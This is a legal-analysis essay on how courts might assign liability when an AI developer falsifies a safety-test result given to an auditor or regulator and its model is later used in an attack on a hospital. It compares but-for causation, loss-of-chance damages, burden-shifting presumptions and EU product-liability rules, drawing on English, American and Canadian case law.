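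The hospital attack is the kind of misuse Ball has in mind, so a certified developer would start with full immunity. Ball suggests legislators could limit the immunity to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage, but the hospital's $10 million is far below that. The patients would have to rely on an exception for developers whose conduct is legally reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

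Reporting "1 in 100" to the private auditor would seem to qualify as deceit. However, Ball doesn't specify whether the deceit must have changed the auditor's decision, and the case could depend on this. Suppose the patients can prove the lie, but there is only a 40 percent chance that the auditor would have refused the certificate if it had known the truth. If proving the lie is enough, the developer loses its immunity. Under wording like Michigan's, the developer keeps it, because the auditor would probably have certified the model anyway.

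Even the shorter wording might bring back the question of what a regulator would have done. A tort claim for deceit usually requires that someone relied on the lie, so the developer could argue that its behaviour does not "legally qualify" as deceitful unless the false figure influenced the auditor. The patients might avoid that argument by alleging recklessness instead, since the developer released a model that it knew could be used against others.

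If the court did ask what the auditor would have done, the auditor's testimony would raise the same doubts as a regulator's. Under Ball's plan, the government can revoke a negligent auditor's licence, and every company the auditor has certified then loses its immunity. An auditor accused of missing the danger would therefore have a strong reason to blame the developer.

*Buckman* would be less of an obstacle here than it was in Michigan. If Congress passed Ball's plan with the exception for deceit, federal law itself would require courts to consider the lie. If a state passed it, the developer would have deceived a private organisation licensed by that state, not a federal agency.

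If the developer lost its immunity, the patients would still have to prove under ordinary tort law that its conduct caused their injuries. Legislators who adopt a plan like Ball's could at least spare them from having to prove twice what someone would have done with the truth. They could provide that a developer loses its immunity if it knowingly misreports a safety test, whether or not the auditor would have acted differently.

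## Loss of chance when the outcome depended on a regulator

If a truthful report would have had a 49 percent chance of saving the hospital's patients, the patients recover nothing under the but-for test. In some kinds of cases, courts instead apply the loss-of-chance approach, which compensates people in proportion to the chance they lost. The patients would then receive $4.9 million for their $10 million loss.

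Courts have applied the loss-of-chance doctrine mainly to patients whose doctors missed a disease and to clients whose lawyers deprived them of an opportunity. The cases against lawyers look more like cases about concealed test results, because they often depend on what a third party would have decided. But those clients lost money, and it is doubtful whether the same rule helps people with physical injuries.

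### What the claimant has lost

In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman missed the interview for a beauty competition because the defendant broke a contract with her. Lord Nicholls explained in the House of Lords case *Gregg v Scott* (2005) that the court in *Chaplin* put a value on her lost chance of being one of the winners, without trying to decide whether she would probably have won.

Under the loss of chance doctrine, a claimant still has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the defendant's conduct cost her the chance of a better outcome. Uncertainty about whether she would have got that outcome affects only how much she receives. If a court lowered the standard of proof instead, someone who had only a 30 percent chance of the better outcome might recover for the whole harm.

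American judges have sometimes disagreed about whether they were relaxing the proof of causation or treating the lost chance as the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Co-op. of Puget Sound*, a 1983 Washington State case, the court assumed that a health care provider had negligently failed to diagnose a man's cancer on his first visit. The delay reduced his chance of survival from 39 to 25 percent, according to Miller (1985), in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative*. He would probably have died anyway, but the court allowed the claim. The lead opinion would have let a jury hold the provider responsible for the death on weaker evidence than usual, while a plurality treated the reduced chance as the injury. Roubik, in *Recovery for "Loss of Chance" in a Wrongful Death Action*, finds neither approach analytically successful and argues that courts should openly accept proof of a mere possibility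 and scale the damages to the probability.

### The Massachusetts formula

The highest court in Massachusetts chose to redefine the injury. Its 2008 decision, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, concerned a man who complained to his doctor of heartburn in 1995 and later of stomach pain. The doctor did not order the tests that revealed his stomach cancer until 1999, and he died that year. The court treated the reduced chance as the harm that the family had to prove, left the ordinary rules of causation alone, and adopted this formula:

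Award = full damages × (chance before the negligence − chance after it)

In the court's example, the full damages for a death are $600,000 and the doctor's negligence reduces the patient's chance of survival from 45 to 15 percent. The family receives 30 percent of $600,000, which is $180,000.

The jury in the actual case did not subtract Matsuyama's remaining chance, which witnesses had put at anywhere from 0 to 5 percent. It multiplied $875,000 by his original 37.5 percent chance and awarded $328,125. Subtracting a 5 percent chance would have reduced the award to about $284,000. The court let the larger figure stand because the defendants had not raised the right objection at trial.

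The formula also underpays if only the families of patients who die can sue. Out of 100 patients like the one in the court's example, 15 survive despite the negligence and 85 die, including 30 whom proper care would have saved. Damages for those 30 deaths are $18 million, but 85 awards of $180,000 total only $15.3 million. Each family would need about $212,000 to make up the difference.

The hospital's patients can avoid this problem. Their chain of probabilities starts from an attack that did happen and is used to estimate the chance that the truth would have prevented it. A court can multiply that chance by $10 million without subtracting anything.

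| Probability that the truth would have prevented the harm | Award under the but-for test | Award under proportional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nothing | $1 million |
| 0.49 | Nothing | $4.9 million |
| 0.52 | $10 million | $5.2 million |
| 0.90 | $10 million | $9 million |

No evidence about an agency could distinguish a 49 percent chance from a 52 percent chance, yet that difference changes the award by $10 million under the but-for test, compared with $300,000 under proportional recovery.

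Patients with a strong case would prefer the but-for test to loss of chance. *Loss of Chance*, a set of jury instructions for Massachusetts, quotes a ruling that a jury may hold a defendant liable for the death or for the lost chance, but not for both.

### How each rule affects a developer's incentives

Suppose 100 developers tell the same lie, a $10 million attack follows each time, and telling the truth would have had a 49 percent chance of preventing each attack. On average, the lies cause 49 of the attacks, or $490 million in harm. Under the but-for test the developers pay nothing, because no victim can show that its attack was probably one of the 49. Under proportional recovery they pay $490 million. If the chance is 52 percent, the lies cause an average of $520 million in harm, and the developers pay $1 billion under the but-for test and $520 million under proportional recovery.

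The but-for test is especially bad at deterring concealment from a weak regulator. A developer that reports to a slow or timid agency can predict that its victims will struggle to prove that disclosure would more likely than not have prevented their harm. The Massachusetts court similarly argued that the all-or-nothing rule protected doctors who were careless with patients already likely to die.

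Baroness Hale replied in *Gregg* that doctors are not mainly motivated by fear of being sued, and that tort law exists to compensate people for damage. Her point about motivation is much weaker for a company that has already falsified a safety result.

Proportional recovery would still deter too little if many lies stayed secret. If victims discovered only half of them, the developers in the first example would pay $245 million for $490 million in harm.

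### Why two English patients lost

English law rejected proportional awards in two medical cases. In *Hotson* (1987), a boy broke his hip in a fall from a tree, and a hospital missed the fracture for five days. The trial judge awarded damages for the loss of a 25 percent chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. The House of Lords reversed the award, reasoning that whether the joint could be saved was already settled when the boy arrived at the hospital. Too few of his blood vessels were probably still intact to save it, so on that view the delay had not deprived him of any chance.

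In *Gregg*, a doctor told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless, when it was cancer. Treatment started nine months late, and his chance of surviving for ten years fell from 42 to 25 percent. His case was harder than *Hotson* because his condition when he saw the doctor did not determine what would happen to him. He still lost, by three votes to two.

Lord Nicholls, dissenting, argued that losing a 45 percent prospect of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55 percent one. He thought that when medical opinion can describe a patient's prospects only as a percentage, the law should do the same. He also pointed out that a patient whose chance falls from 60 to 40 percent can recover damages, while one whose chance falls from 40 percent to nothing cannot.

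The all-or-nothing rule may be even harsher than that comparison suggests. If negligence reduces the chance of survival from 60 to 40 percent for 100 patients, 60 will die, including 40 who would have died anyway. The probability that negligence caused any one of those deaths is therefore only one in three, so a court applying the but-for test strictly would reject those claims too. *Renzi v. Paredes*, a companion case to *Matsuyama*, involved a fall of this kind, from above 50 percent to below it.

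Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, reasoned that everything has a determinate cause, even if nobody knows what it is. Gregg's genes, for example, might already have determined his outcome. The law deals with such ignorance through the burden of proof, so a claimant who can't show the cause loses. Hoffmann also worried about the cost to insurers and the National Health Service, and thought such a large change in the law should be left to Parliament.

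Hale objected that the two rules would not work well together. If a leg is worth £100,000, a patient who lost a 90 percent chance of keeping it would receive £90,000 under proportional recovery, and one who lost a 20 percent chance would receive £20,000. But if patients could choose whichever rule gave them more, the first would claim the full £100,000 and the second would still get £20,000. Hale described this as "heads you lose everything, tails I win something". A court could avoid this problem by applying proportional recovery to both strong and weak cases, though the hospital's patients would then get only $5.2 million for a 52 percent chance.

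Hale also pointed out that Gregg was still alive, so the worst outcome had not happened. The hospital's patients have already been injured, so this difficulty does not arise for them.

### Allied Maples and what someone else would have done

English courts are far more willing to award damages when a professional's mistake deprives a client of the chance that someone else would have acted. In 1989 the retailer Allied Maples was buying furniture shops from the Gillow group. Gillow's lawyers struck out a warranty that would have protected the buyer against liabilities from old leases, and Allied Maples's solicitors failed to explain the risk. Those liabilities later caused Allied Maples substantial losses.

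In the Court of Appeal's *Allied Maples Group Ltd v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), Lord Justice Stuart-Smith rejected the solicitors' argument that their client had to prove Gillow would probably have restored some protection. Allied Maples did have to prove on the balance of probabilities that, with proper advice, it would have gone back and asked. Once it had proved that, even narrowly, the court would treat it as certain. But for Gillow's answer, it needed to show only a real or substantial chance of success, not a speculative one. That chance could be below 50 percent, and its size would determine the damages.

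A claim about a hidden test result has much the same structure. The developer's breach kept information from someone who needed it, and the harm depended on whether a third party would have acted. Stuart-Smith also rejected the argument that the lack of testimony from Gillow made the chance speculative. A court may infer a third party's attitude from the circumstances, which would help the patients if the regulator's officials refused to give evidence.

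*Spring v Guardian Assurance* is an even closer parallel. An employer carelessly gave a former employee a bad reference, and Lord Lowry said that the employee had to prove only that he had lost a reasonable chance of the job, not that the company reading the reference would otherwise have hired him. An inaccurate reference influences a prospective employer's decision much as a false test result influences a regulator's.

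Claimants can recover a substantial sum under this rule even if the chance they lost was below 50 percent. CMS Law-Now's *Claim against professional for loss of a chance* (2000) describes a claim in which the defendants had to pay 40 percent of the loss.

Lord Justice Millett accepted the legal rule in *Allied Maples* but thought there was no evidence of a real chance. Gillow could have refused for any commercial reason, and its answer would have depended on how it judged its bargaining position. Millett warned against pressing a reluctant witness to say whether the chance was 50, 40 or 30 percent. A witness who says "we might have yielded; we might not" is speculating, not describing a 50 percent chance.

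Millett contrasted Gillow, who owed nobody an explanation, with decision-makers who have to justify their choices by objective criteria, such as competition judges or a court hearing a lawsuit. A regulator is closer to the second group, because its officials have to justify an order under the law that empowers them to make it. But a regulator with broad discretion and no past decisions to study is harder to predict than a court. There would have been no chance of a withdrawal order from a Californian agency with no power to restrict the model, however alarming its officials found the truth.

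### How the rule divides the patients' chain

The UK Supreme Court's *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019) shows that the result can depend on whether the claimant or someone else had to take a step. Frank Perry, a retired miner with a hand condition caused by vibrating tools, settled his compensation claim for £11,600. His solicitors had negligently failed to advise him properly about a further award for people who needed help with tasks such as gardening. To win damages from them, he had to prove on the balance of probabilities that he would have made an honest claim for that award. The trial judge didn't believe him, partly because photographs showed him fishing when he said he had given it up. He received nothing, although the judge would have put the claim's chance of success at 80 percent if he had been truthful.

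The hospital's patients didn't have to take any step of their own, so they can't lose for the reason Perry did. But Hoffmann noted in *Gregg* that a claimant must also prove on the balance of probabilities what the defendant would have done. That requirement could affect the third link, that the regulator's action would have removed the danger, if removing it depended on the developer carrying out a repair.

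In the invented chain, that link had a probability of 0.80. A court that treated it as proved would leave it out of the calculation, which would raise the patients' chance from 0.49 to about 0.61 and their award from $4.9 million to about $6.1 million. But if the link had a probability of only 0.45, they would receive nothing, even if the regulator had been almost certain to act.

English courts multiply the probabilities of the links in a causal chain that depend on other people, although American juries almost never multiply probabilities. The Estates Gazette reports a property case in which a £97,000 loss was multiplied by 50 percent for one uncertain event and by 70 percent for the chance of reaching an agreement, which gave £33,950 for that part of the claim.

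### Whether the rule covers physical injury

Allied Maples and Perry were both suing over lost money. Hale quoted the legal scholar Tony Weir, who defended treating such claims differently because losing a chance of profit is like losing a smaller profit, whereas losing a chance of keeping a leg is not the same kind of thing as losing the leg. On this view, neither the patients' injuries nor the damaged equipment would qualify for loss-of-chance damages. The hospital's lost revenue would fit the doctrine better, though California may not allow a claim for lost revenue alone.

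The patients could answer with Hoffmann's own reasoning. He argued that laws of nature determined Gregg's fate, but he called human decisions a striking exception because the law treats people as free to choose. That may partly explain why courts compensate people for losing the chance that someone else would have acted. Hoffmann did not decide whether such compensation could extend to physical injury, because Gregg's case did not depend on a third party's decision.

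Nicholls gave another argument in the House of Lords. It makes some sense to treat a past event as all or nothing, because it either happened or didn't, but with a hypothetical event there is no hidden fact for the court to discover. If no regulator considered the true test result, there is no decision on it for evidence to reveal.

But Hoffmann's distinction is open to doubt. Stevens (2005), in a mailing-list message titled *Gregg v Scott* and sent on the day of the decision, quoted an old judicial remark that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. If an agency had a firm internal policy of ignoring results below a certain level, its response would have been as predictable as the fate of the boy's hip in *Hotson*. Hoffmann also explained the third-party cases on the ground that most involved a financial chance resembling property, like a lottery ticket.

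An English trial judge would probably find the hospital case too similar to *Gregg* to award the patients proportional damages. The UK Supreme Court would have more freedom, and could allow such damages where the outcome depended on a regulator's decision without overruling *Gregg*.

### Extending the American doctrine beyond medicine

By 2015, 24 American states had adopted some version of loss of chance and 17 had rejected it. The Massachusetts court expressly limited its ruling to medical malpractice, but only some of its reasons would exclude the hospital's patients. One reason was that sick people often start with a chance below 50 percent, which may also be true of people whose safety depended on a regulator. Another was that doctors are better able than their patients to prevent the harm, which is also true of a developer that knows its failure rate. But the court also relied on the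 doctor's undertaking to do everything reasonable to improve the patient's chances, and an AI developer has made no such promise to hospital patients it has never met.

The court's remaining reason was that doctors have survival statistics. No such statistics exist for decisions by AI regulators. The court distinguished how large a probability is from how confidently anyone can estimate it. A 49 percent chance based on the records of many cancer patients deserves more confidence than the same figure based on one expert's opinion of what the European Commission would have done.

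But the lack of statistics should not defeat the claim. English courts have long valued lost lawsuits without them. Nicholls thought these cases were in one respect easier than medical ones, because a judge can examine the issues and evidence in the lost lawsuit, while nobody can know how a particular patient would have responded to treatment. Even medical cases don't rest on statistics alone. In *Marshall v Schembri* (2020), the appeal court accepted that statistics had a legitimate role but emphasised that the trial judge had focused on the dead woman's own condition. A court could similarly examine what the hidden test measured, what powers the regulator had and what its officials had written about comparable dangers.

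Mistakes in estimating the chance would also affect damages less. If the true chance was 40 percent and the court estimated it at 55, the patients would receive $5.5 million instead of $4 million. Under the but-for test, the same mistake would give them $10 million instead of nothing.

The developer might try to reduce the estimate by arguing that the regulator would have mishandled a truthful report. One question in *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (ICLR, 2011) was similar: whether to presume that a hospital would have treated a child competently if her doctor had referred her on time. The hospital had also been negligent. Mackenzie reports in *clinical negligence* that the child won, with one judge dissenting. Presuming that the regulator would have acted competently would help people suing the developer less, because a competent regulator might still have chosen a mild response.

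### Whose chance it was

A developer could also object that the patients never had a chance of their own to lose. The woman in *Chaplin* had a contract, and Gregg was the patient of the doctor he sued. The hospital's patients had no right to make a regulator act and may never have heard of it.

The solicitors in *Allied Maples* raised a related objection, that their client had never had a legal right to better terms from Gillow. Stuart-Smith replied that a lost chance to escape a liability should be treated like a lost chance to win something. But the solicitors clearly owed their client a duty to protect its interests, and the patients' claim depends on someone having owed them a similar duty.

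Whether they have one depends on the purpose of the rule the developer broke. Nicholls argued that the law should compensate a patient who loses "the very thing it was the doctor's duty to protect". If a legislature requires developers to report dangerous test results so that officials can protect the public, the duty is arguably meant to secure the chance of that protection. But if a court reads the statute as meant only to give the state information, as the majority in *Randi W.* might have done, the patients have lost nothing that the developer owed them. That reading seems a more serious obstacle than the lack of statistics, because better evidence can't remove it.

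### Small chances and very large claims

Proportional recovery could also produce very large claims from small chances. Suppose the same model helped attackers harm 1,000 hospitals at a cost of $10 million each, for a total loss of $10 billion. Even if a truthful report had only a 2 percent chance of preventing the attacks, the developer would owe $200 million. Hospitals that escaped attack might also sue, arguing that the lie had exposed them to danger.

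Courts could require actual harm, which would exclude the hospitals that escaped it, and they could reject the weakest claims under the rule that a chance must be real or substantial. Stuart-Smith declined to state a minimum percentage. Nicholls gave a one in three or one in four chance as an example of one whose loss should qualify. But a firm minimum of 25 percent would recreate the problem of the 50 percent threshold on a smaller scale, because the developer would owe nothing at 24 percent and $2.5 billion at 25 percent.

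Another difficulty arises when every victim's chance depended on the same decision. If 1,000 doctors each make a separate mistake, some cause harm and others don't, so proportional awards add up to roughly the total harm the doctors caused. But a single regulator would have stopped the attacks on all 1,000 hospitals or on none. The lie therefore caused all $10 billion of the loss or none of it, and an award of $200 million is wrong either way. It would be accurate only as an average over many such lies. The but-for test avoids awards between nothing and the full loss, but a court that put the chance at 51 percent would make the developer pay all $10 billion.

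## Presumptions against a party that hid the evidence

Proportional damages split the cost of not knowing what a regulator would have done. A presumption puts all of it on one side, by treating a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. The hospital's patients would like the court to presume that the truth would have saved them, and they can argue for this in three steps:

1. Nobody knows how the regulator would have responded, because the developer hid the result.
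2. A wrongdoer should not profit from uncertainty that it created.
3. The developer should therefore have to prove that the regulator would not have prevented the harm.

Courts have accepted versions of this argument since at least 1722, though seldom when the missing fact was an official's decision.

### Whether the developer created the uncertainty

The lie created the uncertainty in the sense that, if the developer had reported "12 in 100", the patients could have found out whether the regulator would act. But almost every other wrong creates the same kind of uncertainty. A speeding driver makes it impossible to observe what would have happened at the legal speed, and courts still expect an injured pedestrian to prove that the speed mattered. If this uncertainty were enough to shift the burden of proof, the burden would shift in nearly every negligence case.

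The presumption works better when the wrongdoer has removed evidence of something that existed. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. The goldsmith could have settled the matter by showing the stones. A developer that hid evaluation results cannot produce a record of the regulator's decision, because the regulator never made one.

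*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), decided by the Supreme Court of California, is closer to the hospital case. A man and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool while nobody was watching. The motel had broken a statute that required it to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none. The family couldn't show how the two had drowned, but the court unanimously put the burden on the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. By not providing a lifeguard, the motel had foreseeably deprived the swimmers of protection and also left their family without a witness who could explain what happened.

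The patients can say much the same about a truthful report, which would have alerted officials and left a record of how they responded. However, the family in *Haft* had already shown that an attentive lifeguard would have noticed the emergency, because the pool was small and nobody else was in it. The court thought a rescue very likely and described its rule as one for cases with a "substantial probability" that the negligence was a cause. The rule would not help patients whose regulator had no power to withdraw the model. If the developer had lied to the European Commission, the patients would still need some evidence that 12 failures in 100 would have led officials to act.

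*Haft* could also help the patients if the developer argues that it could lawfully have stayed silent. The motel argued that it should be liable only for the missing sign, because a sign would have satisfied the statute, and that the swimmers hardly needed one because they could see there was no lifeguard. The court refused to measure the motel's liability by the cheaper option when the motel had provided neither a sign nor a lifeguard. The analogy is imperfect because the court read the statute as primarily requiring lifeguards, with signs as a substitute.

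Some of the uncertainty would be just as great if the developer had not lied. The Commission has a short record on AI, and the attacker might have been able to use another model.

### Whether the developer profits from the uncertainty

The principle that wrongdoers shouldn't profit can't decide who should bear the risk of a mistake, because whether the developer profited depends on whether the truth would have helped, which is the point in dispute. If the regulator would have ignored the true figure, the lie injured nobody, and a developer that pays no damages has not profited from any uncertainty.

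The court in *Haft* relied on *Summers v. Tice*, in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third and a pellet from one of the guns hit him. Each shooter had to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Justice Traynor later defended this rule, arguing that holding a careless person liable for an injury someone else caused is better than leaving an innocent victim with nothing. But one of the two hunters had certainly caused the injury, whereas in the hospital case the attack might have happened even if the developer had told the truth.

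Suppose 100 developers lie, a $10 million attack follows each lie, and the truth would have prevented 10 of the attacks. If no developer can prove that its own lie made no difference, a presumption of causation makes them pay $1 billion for $100 million in harm. If the truth would have prevented 49 attacks, the presumption overcharges them by $510 million, while the but-for test undercharges them by $490 million. These errors are about the same size, and leaving injured patients unpaid seems worse than overcharging companies that lied about safety. The presumption is much harder to defend on this ground when the truth would have prevented only 10 attacks.

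### How much shifting the burden would change

In the hypothetical chain from the false report to the attack, the patients had a 49 percent chance of being saved. If the court shifts the burden for the whole chain, the developer must show that the harm would probably have happened anyway. The developer still wins, because that probability is 51 percent. When both sides accept the probabilities, shifting the burden changes the outcome only if the chance is exactly 50 percent. It matters far more when there is too little evidence to estimate the probability, because the side with the burden then loses.

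A presumption about the regulator alone would help the patients more. Suppose the court presumes that the regulator would have understood the result and acted in time. The developer can't rebut this, because the probability that both are true is 0.72. The patients then have to prove only that the action would have removed the danger and prevented the harm. The probability of that is 0.80 × 0.85, or 0.68, so they recover $10 million. This presumption also fits the argument better, since the lie obscured the regulator's response, not the attacker's alternatives.

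### Warnings that never reached the user

When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, many American courts already apply a similar rule, the heeding presumption, which presumes that the user would have heeded an adequate warning. Without it, the main evidence is often the injured person's own testimony about what they would have done, given with hindsight and with money at stake.

Boivin's *Factual Causation in the Law of Manufacturer Failure to Warn* distinguishes two causal links. "Injury causation" connects a product's danger to the injury, and "decision causation" connects the missing warning to the user's choice. Boivin considers decision causation always open to debate, and wants courts to presume that consumers normally read and act on safety labels. The presumption need not accurately describe how people behave. New Jersey's highest court adopted it in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993)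 largely to encourage manufacturers to give warnings.

In *Hollis v. Dow Corning Corp* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a warning that should have reached a patient through her surgeon. Susan Hollis received breast implants in 1983, and one later ruptured. Dow Corning had not adequately warned her surgeon of that risk. The company argued that a better warning would have made no difference, because the surgeon already knew about ruptures and mentioned them to only 20 to 30 percent of his patients. But by 1989, after Dow had issued a fuller warning, he was telling all his patients, which was evidence against the company's argument.

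Hollis still had to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known of the risk, and the court believed her. But five of the seven judges held that she didn't have to prove what her surgeon would have done, and that Dow could not escape liability by showing that he would not have warned her. Justice La Forest reasoned that Dow owed the warning to Hollis herself, and that the law let Dow warn her through the surgeon only for practical reasons. Otherwise she might recover from nobody, because the surgeon might not have been negligent given what he knew, and Dow could argue that he would not have passed on a warning anyway.

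Justice Sopinka, dissenting, thought failing to take a pointless step cannot cause an injury. He would have reversed the burden of proof only if the defendant had destroyed the means of proof or controlled the evidence. McInnes, in *Causation in Tort Law*, similarly accuses the court of manipulating basic principles in its failure-to-warn cases.

The hospital's patients could face the same problem as Hollis. They would struggle to sue an agency for failing to act on a result it never saw, and the developer would argue that the agency would not have acted anyway. But Dow owed its duty to Hollis, and the surgeon was only meant to pass the warning on, whereas a developer reports to a regulator so that officials can decide what to do. A duty to publish results, as in California, looks more like Dow's duty, because the hospital is part of the public. Under that kind of duty, the patients would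 have to show what the hospital would have done with the information.

California has not gone as far as Canada. In *Petitioner's Motion for Judicial Notice*, Esfandiari, Alarcon and Wisner (2022) asked the state's highest court to consider *Hollis* in their client's claim against a medical device maker. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), the court let her rely on what a prudent patient would have decided after a stronger warning, but required her to prove that her doctor would have passed that warning on.

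### Wrongs that raise the risk

A court can also infer causation from the purpose of the rule that the defendant broke. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (Second Circuit, 1998), the government admitted that its staff had negligently prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug. She developed a rare and fatal lung disease. Her husband had to show that the excess dose, and not just the drug, had caused the disease, but too few people had ever taken that much for any statistics to exist.

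Judge Calabresi upheld the award. When an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence to the contrary. Calabresi's example was a collision at night involving a vehicle without lights. The vehicle's driver might escape liability by pointing to bright street lights or a full moon.

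The patients could argue that the law requires honest reports because hidden dangers make attacks more likely, and that such an attack followed. But Calabresi was writing about cases with a strong causal link, and one of the husband's experts had testified that the timing of the illness pointed to the overdose. Abraham (2013) calls this kind of reasoning "self-proving causation" and objects that courts can often rely only on intuition to decide which wrongs belong in such a category.

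A wrong can also raise the risk of injury without being the probable cause of a particular injury. If lying raises the number of attacks from 10 to 15 per 1,000 models, the lies caused only a third of the attacks. A wrong is the more likely explanation for an injury only if it more than doubles the risk. In the invented chain, telling the truth would still have left a 51 percent chance of the attack that happened, so the lie slightly less than doubled the risk.

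British courts sometimes accept proof that a defendant increased the risk of harm in place of proof that it caused the harm. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), an employer provided no showers, so a man who worked in brick kilns had to cycle home covered in dust. He developed dermatitis. Doctors could not say that washing would probably have prevented it, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because the employer had materially increased the risk. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the Lords also allowed claims over workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos, although science could not show whose asbestos had caused the cancer. But in *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), where a premature baby's blindness had several possible causes besides a hospital's mistake, the Lords required the usual proof that the mistake had caused it.

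*McGhee* partly resembles the hospital case. Some contact with dust was a lawful part of the job, and the employer's failure to provide showers prolonged it. Similarly, a developer may lawfully release a model that carries some risk, and a lie may prolong the public's exposure. But the English exception exists mainly because of gaps in medical science, and English courts already apply the loss-of-chance rule in *Allied Maples* to doubts about what another person would have decided.

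Canadian law briefly came closer to helping people like the patients. *Material Contribution to Justice* describes an exception to the but-for test, from *Resurfice v. Hanke* (2007), for claims that cannot be proved because of the limits of science. The court's second example was a claim where it may be impossible to prove what a particular person would have done, such as a blood donor who should have been warned not to donate. The patients face the same problem in proving what a regulator would have done. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), however, the same court limited the exception to cases with more than one wrongdoer.

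### Destroyed records and suppressed evidence

If the developer deleted its test logs, California jurors could infer that the logs would have hurt its case. Federal courts are stricter about lost electronic records, and tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavorable only if the party meant to keep them from its opponent. Either rule could help the patients prove that the real figure was 12 in 100, but not how the regulator would have responded, because even the most damaging logs would contain only facts about the model. Deleted messages about the regulator would be more useful, since jurors could infer that the developer had feared a strong response.

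American criminal law has a lower standard for a very similar question. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the accused. If they hide it, a convicted person has to show only a "reasonable probability" that the result would have been different, which *United States v. Bagley* (1985) defined as one large enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) confirmed that this can be less than an even chance, and that courts must consider all the suppressed evidence together.

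The patients' 49 percent would very likely meet that test. But the usual remedy for a *Brady* violation is a new trial, at which a jury can consider the hidden evidence. A court cannot rerun the regulator's decision with the true test result to see whether the attack would have been prevented. Like the exception for egregious lies in *Therasense*, the *Brady* standard is better suited to reopening a decision than to awarding $10 million. It would work well for deciding whether to review a licence that a developer obtained with a false report.

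### The EU's presumptions about defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) brings software, including AI systems, under the EU's rules on defective products, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model released in November 2026 would stay under the old rules unless a later update changed it substantially.

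According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. On 5 December, they had four days left. A directive does not normally bind private companies by itself, so patients in a country that missed the deadline would have to sue under the older national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

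Under the new rules, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

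Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's reason, quoted in National Law Review, is that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person". A manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers hiding evidence from the court, so a developer that lied to the Commission's AI Office but later gave the court its records would not trigger it. The patients might argue that the false report broke a mandatory safety requirement, but a duty to report is probably not a requirement about the product. The presumptions about causation concern the link between the defect and the injury, so they don't establish what the regulator would have done. They help patients who sue over the weak safeguards instead of the false report.

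The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission introduced in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, looked more promising because it dealt with a developer's fault. It would have presumed a causal link between the fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. The claimant would have had to show that the developer had breached a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output had caused the harm. But the preamble gave a failure to file required documents with the authorities as an example of a breach that would not trigger the presumption in a claim for physical injury, and that example is very close to the hospital case.

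### The case against shifting the burden

In California, a developer would probably cite the state supreme court's decision in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001) first. Criminals had attacked the plaintiff at an apartment complex, and her expert testified that proper security would have made the crime substantially less likely. The majority held that this did not prove causation, over a dissent by Justice Kennard. The hospital attack was also a crime by someone else, and the patients make a similar argument that the developer could have made it less likely.

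The developer could add that it doesn't control the evidence. The regulator owns the files, officials may refuse to testify, and the developer would have to prove a negative about people it doesn't employ. This objection is stronger here than in *Haft*, where the motel was familiar with its own pool. The patients can reply that the developer deals with the regulator regularly and understands it better than they do.

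A presumption would also settle the regulator's response for every victim at once. In the example of the 1,000 hospitals, the developer might owe the full $10 billion because it couldn't prove how the regulator would have reacted to one number. And if any omission could trigger the presumption, developers would protect themselves by sending regulators everything, which was one of the Supreme Court's worries in *Buckman*.

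Fraud cases show how a court might give defendants a fair chance to answer. Waters (2024), in *Plausible Cause*, discusses companies that pay doctors illegal kickbacks and then bill the government. Waters would require the plaintiff to show that this kind of scheme plausibly leads to such bills, then shift the burden to the company to prove that the kickbacks were not a but-for cause. Waters rejects a looser theory because it could hold companies liable for lawful conduct. In 2025 the appeals court that had decided *D'Agostino* instead required the government to prove but-for causation in such cases.

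These objections are convincing against a presumption that covers every omission. They are weaker when a developer knowingly changes "12" to "1", because reporting the true number would have required no extra paperwork or difficult judgement about what to include.

### What a court could presume about a regulator

The heeding presumption is plausible partly because people who read a warning can protect themselves, and doctors who read one have a professional duty to their patient. But a regulator has to consider everyone who benefits from the model, has limited staff, and can choose a mild response. Presuming that the regulator "would have acted" is therefore too vague to be useful.

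In a passage quoted in *Hollis*, an Ontario judge assumed that a doctor would not ignore a proper warning or otherwise act negligently. Courts could fairly assume the same about officials. They could then assume that an official would have read the report, understood it and reached a decision within a reasonable time, but not that the decision would have been strict, because a competent official might only have asked for more tests. The patients should have to prove that the official's response would have removed the danger, unless the agency had announced in advance what it would do about such a result.

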